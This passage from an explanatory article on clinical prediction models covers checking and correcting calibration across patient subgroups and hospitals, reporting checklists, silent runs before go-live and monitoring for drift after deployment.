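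The model ranked Black and white patients about equally well, so comparing AUROCs would have missed the difference in calibration between the two groups. Calibration was similar in community and larger hospitals, except that the model overestimated risk somewhat more in tertiary centres.

Adding the same number to every patient's logit cannot close a gap between men and women. Yet after the intercept-only correction, which Liou and colleagues also tried, the reported intercepts were 0.39 for men and 0.40 for women. They must have fitted a separate correction for each sex, though their methods section does not mention it. The right-hand column is therefore probably not evidence that a single correction works. With one correction for everyone, a corrected risk of 25% would mean a true risk of roughly 20% for women and 31% for men.

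Separate corrections are feasible when each group has thousands of events, as here, but they need justification. As Swaminathan and colleagues point out, giving a racial group its own intercept amounts to adding race as a predictor, which researchers generally avoid unless they have a strong causal reason.

The study also shows the effect of correcting the risks but keeping the old cut-offs. The five hospitals had chosen cut-offs between 0.44 and 0.58 to balance sensitivity and specificity. After recalibration, sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.35 and specificity rose from 0.74 to 0.93. If the hospitals believed that a dietitian's visit was worthwhile only at a risk of at least 50%, this was an improvement, with net benefit rising from about −0.026 to 0.027. At a 20% threshold, which seems more plausible for a harmless visit, flagging on the original scores was much better, with a net benefit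 of 0.124 against 0.068. The remedy is to keep the corrected risks and choose a new threshold.

Two features of the study may distort the calibration results. Liou and colleagues used each patient's highest daily prediction, which raises the predicted risks. They also included only patients whom a dietitian had evaluated, and dietitians used the model to decide whom to see.

In the intensive care study, the Boston test patients included 895 Black patients, for whom the full-input version of the network predicted about 91 deaths and 69 occurred. The AUROC for these patients was 0.91, slightly better than the overall 0.90. Among patients aged 80 or over, the AUROC was only 0.85, but the average predicted risk was within half a percentage point of the observed death rate. A subgroup's AUROC is therefore a poor guide to its calibration, and vice versa. Ismukhamedova and colleagues treat these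 results as exploratory because they examined many subgroups without adjusting for how many they examined.

### Checking other hospitals

A hospital group that wants to share one model needs to run the same check for each hospital. The table gives results for the version of the intensive care network that uses only structured records. Errors are predicted minus observed risk, in percentage points.

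| Test patients | Died within 30 days | AUROC | Average error | Error in the tenth at highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, where it was built (9,806) | 10.6% | 0.90 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| Bern (33,666) | 6.1% | 0.83 | −1.8 | −5.1 |
| Stanford (2,575) | 10.0% | 0.77 | +1.6 | +16.7 |
| 208 US hospitals (138,868) | 9.2% | 0.73 | +1.9 | +9.2 |

Although the average errors are all below 2 points, the network was miscalibrated for the patients at highest risk, whom an alert would pick out. It predicted too few deaths among them in Boston and Bern and far too many at Stanford and in the 208 hospitals. The Stanford error is imprecise, with an interval of 10.5 to 22.9 points, but the network clearly overpredicted deaths there. No single correction could work for all the hospitals outside Boston, because lowering the high predicted risks would improve calibration at Stanford and worsen it in Bern.

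The researchers fitted temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, on Boston patients and applied it everywhere. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.027 to 0.018 in Bern, barely changed at Stanford, and rose from 0.029 to 0.036 in the 208 hospitals. When they fitted corrections on each place's own outcomes, temperature scaling was enough for Bern, but Stanford needed Platt scaling, which overcorrected in the 208 hospitals. This is good evidence for checking calibration locally, although the Bern and Stanford databases lack times of death, so the researchers had to infer them from other records.

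### What to write down

Two checklists cover most of what a later reader needs. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* has 27 items on what to report but does not prescribe how to do the analysis. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging whether the work is sound, 16 on building a model and 18 on evaluating one. The table pairs the two checklists' entries on calibration.

| What to write down | TRIPOD+AI items | Matching question for a reviewer |
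|---|---|---|
| Patients and events in each half, and the reason for that sample size | 10, 21 | Was the sample size reasonable? |
| The formula or code that produced the risks, and the handling of missing data | 11, 12g | Did the analysts handle missing data appropriately? |
| Differences from the patients used to build the model | 16, 20c | Are the patients representative? |
| The correction, its coefficients and the performance afterwards | 12f, 24 | Did the analysts avoid testing on the data they used for fitting? |
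| Any balancing of the classes, and recalibration after it | 13 | Did the test data keep the natural event rate? |
| The calibration plot and other measures, with intervals, for subgroups and hospitals | 12d, 12e, 23a, 23b | Did the analysts assess calibration, discrimination and net benefit? |
| Weaknesses and their likely effect | 26 | |

The eFalls study would fail the question about testing on the fitting data, because its perfect slope came from the same patients used to fit the correction. Moons and colleagues leave room for judgement, and one "no" does not automatically make the whole analysis unreliable.

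The most important entries in the smaller invented hospital's record are the correction's intercept and slope and the results from the assessment half, which fit in a few lines. The record should also give the threshold, the reason for choosing it, and the name of the person who can switch the model off.

### A silent run before go-live

In a silent run, the model calculates risks for new patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the results. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, recommends this step between testing on past records and using the model in care. A silent run lets a hospital examine the model's performance, the quality of the incoming data and the fit with staff routines without affecting treatment.

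Past records are a poor guide to live data because they include values that were filed late. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found that staff had filed 11.0% of the bedside observations and 10.4% of the laboratory results from the first six hours after those six hours had ended. The researchers excluded these values. Keeping them would test the model on information that would not yet be available at the bedside.

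A silent run could go as follows:

1. Connect the frozen model and its correction to the live records, and store each risk with its time and inputs.
2. After a few weeks, recalculate the same risks from the completed records. Large differences point to late or changed data.
3. Count the patients above the threshold each day, and check that there are enough nurses to visit them.
4. When follow-up is complete, calculate the O:E ratio and draw the calibration curve.

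The first three steps need no outcomes and can reveal a fault within weeks. The fourth takes longer because it does need them. At an event rate of 12%, the hospital needs about 830 patients to observe 100 readmissions, which is enough to check the predicted total to within about 20%.

### Checks after go-live

A model's calibration changes over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that one good test cannot show that a model works where doctors will use it, partly because patients and measurements keep changing. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model that came to underestimate risk, possibly because doctors now take twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six and pathologists assign high grades more often.

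Calibration can drift within about a year. In the malnutrition study, the corrected model's calibration slope must have been 1 in the 2021 and 2022 patients used to fit the correction, but it was 0.88 (interval 0.86 to 0.91) in the 2023 patients. The fit used more than 11,000 cases of malnutrition to estimate two numbers, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The ICI was still only 0.01, so the drift was a reason to monitor the model rather than replace it.

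How often to check depends on the number of events. If the invented hospital treats 1,000 such patients a year, about 30 are readmitted each quarter, and a perfect model's quarterly O:E ratio could fall anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.4. Quarterly checks can therefore catch only gross faults, such as a broken data feed. The slope and curve are worth rechecking once a year and after any known change, such as a new laboratory method or treatment guideline. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With four checks a year at the 5% level, a perfect model has about a one in five chance of failing at least one.

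*From bedside to bench*, a 2026 article, warns that testing a model after deployment brings its own difficulties. For example, a useful model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the nurses' visits prevent a third of readmissions in the group with a corrected risk of 27%. The observed readmission rate falls to 18%, so the model seems to overestimate risk. If an analyst then recalibrated it, these patients would fall below the 20% threshold and lose the visits that were preventing readmissions.

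The hospital can guard against this by recording who received a visit. Patients below the threshold get no visits, so their outcomes can still be used to check the lower part of the curve. For patients above it, the silent run is the last measurement unaffected by the visits. If their event rate falls after go-live while the rate below the threshold stays the same, the visits are a more likely cause than drift, and the analysts should leave the correction unchanged.
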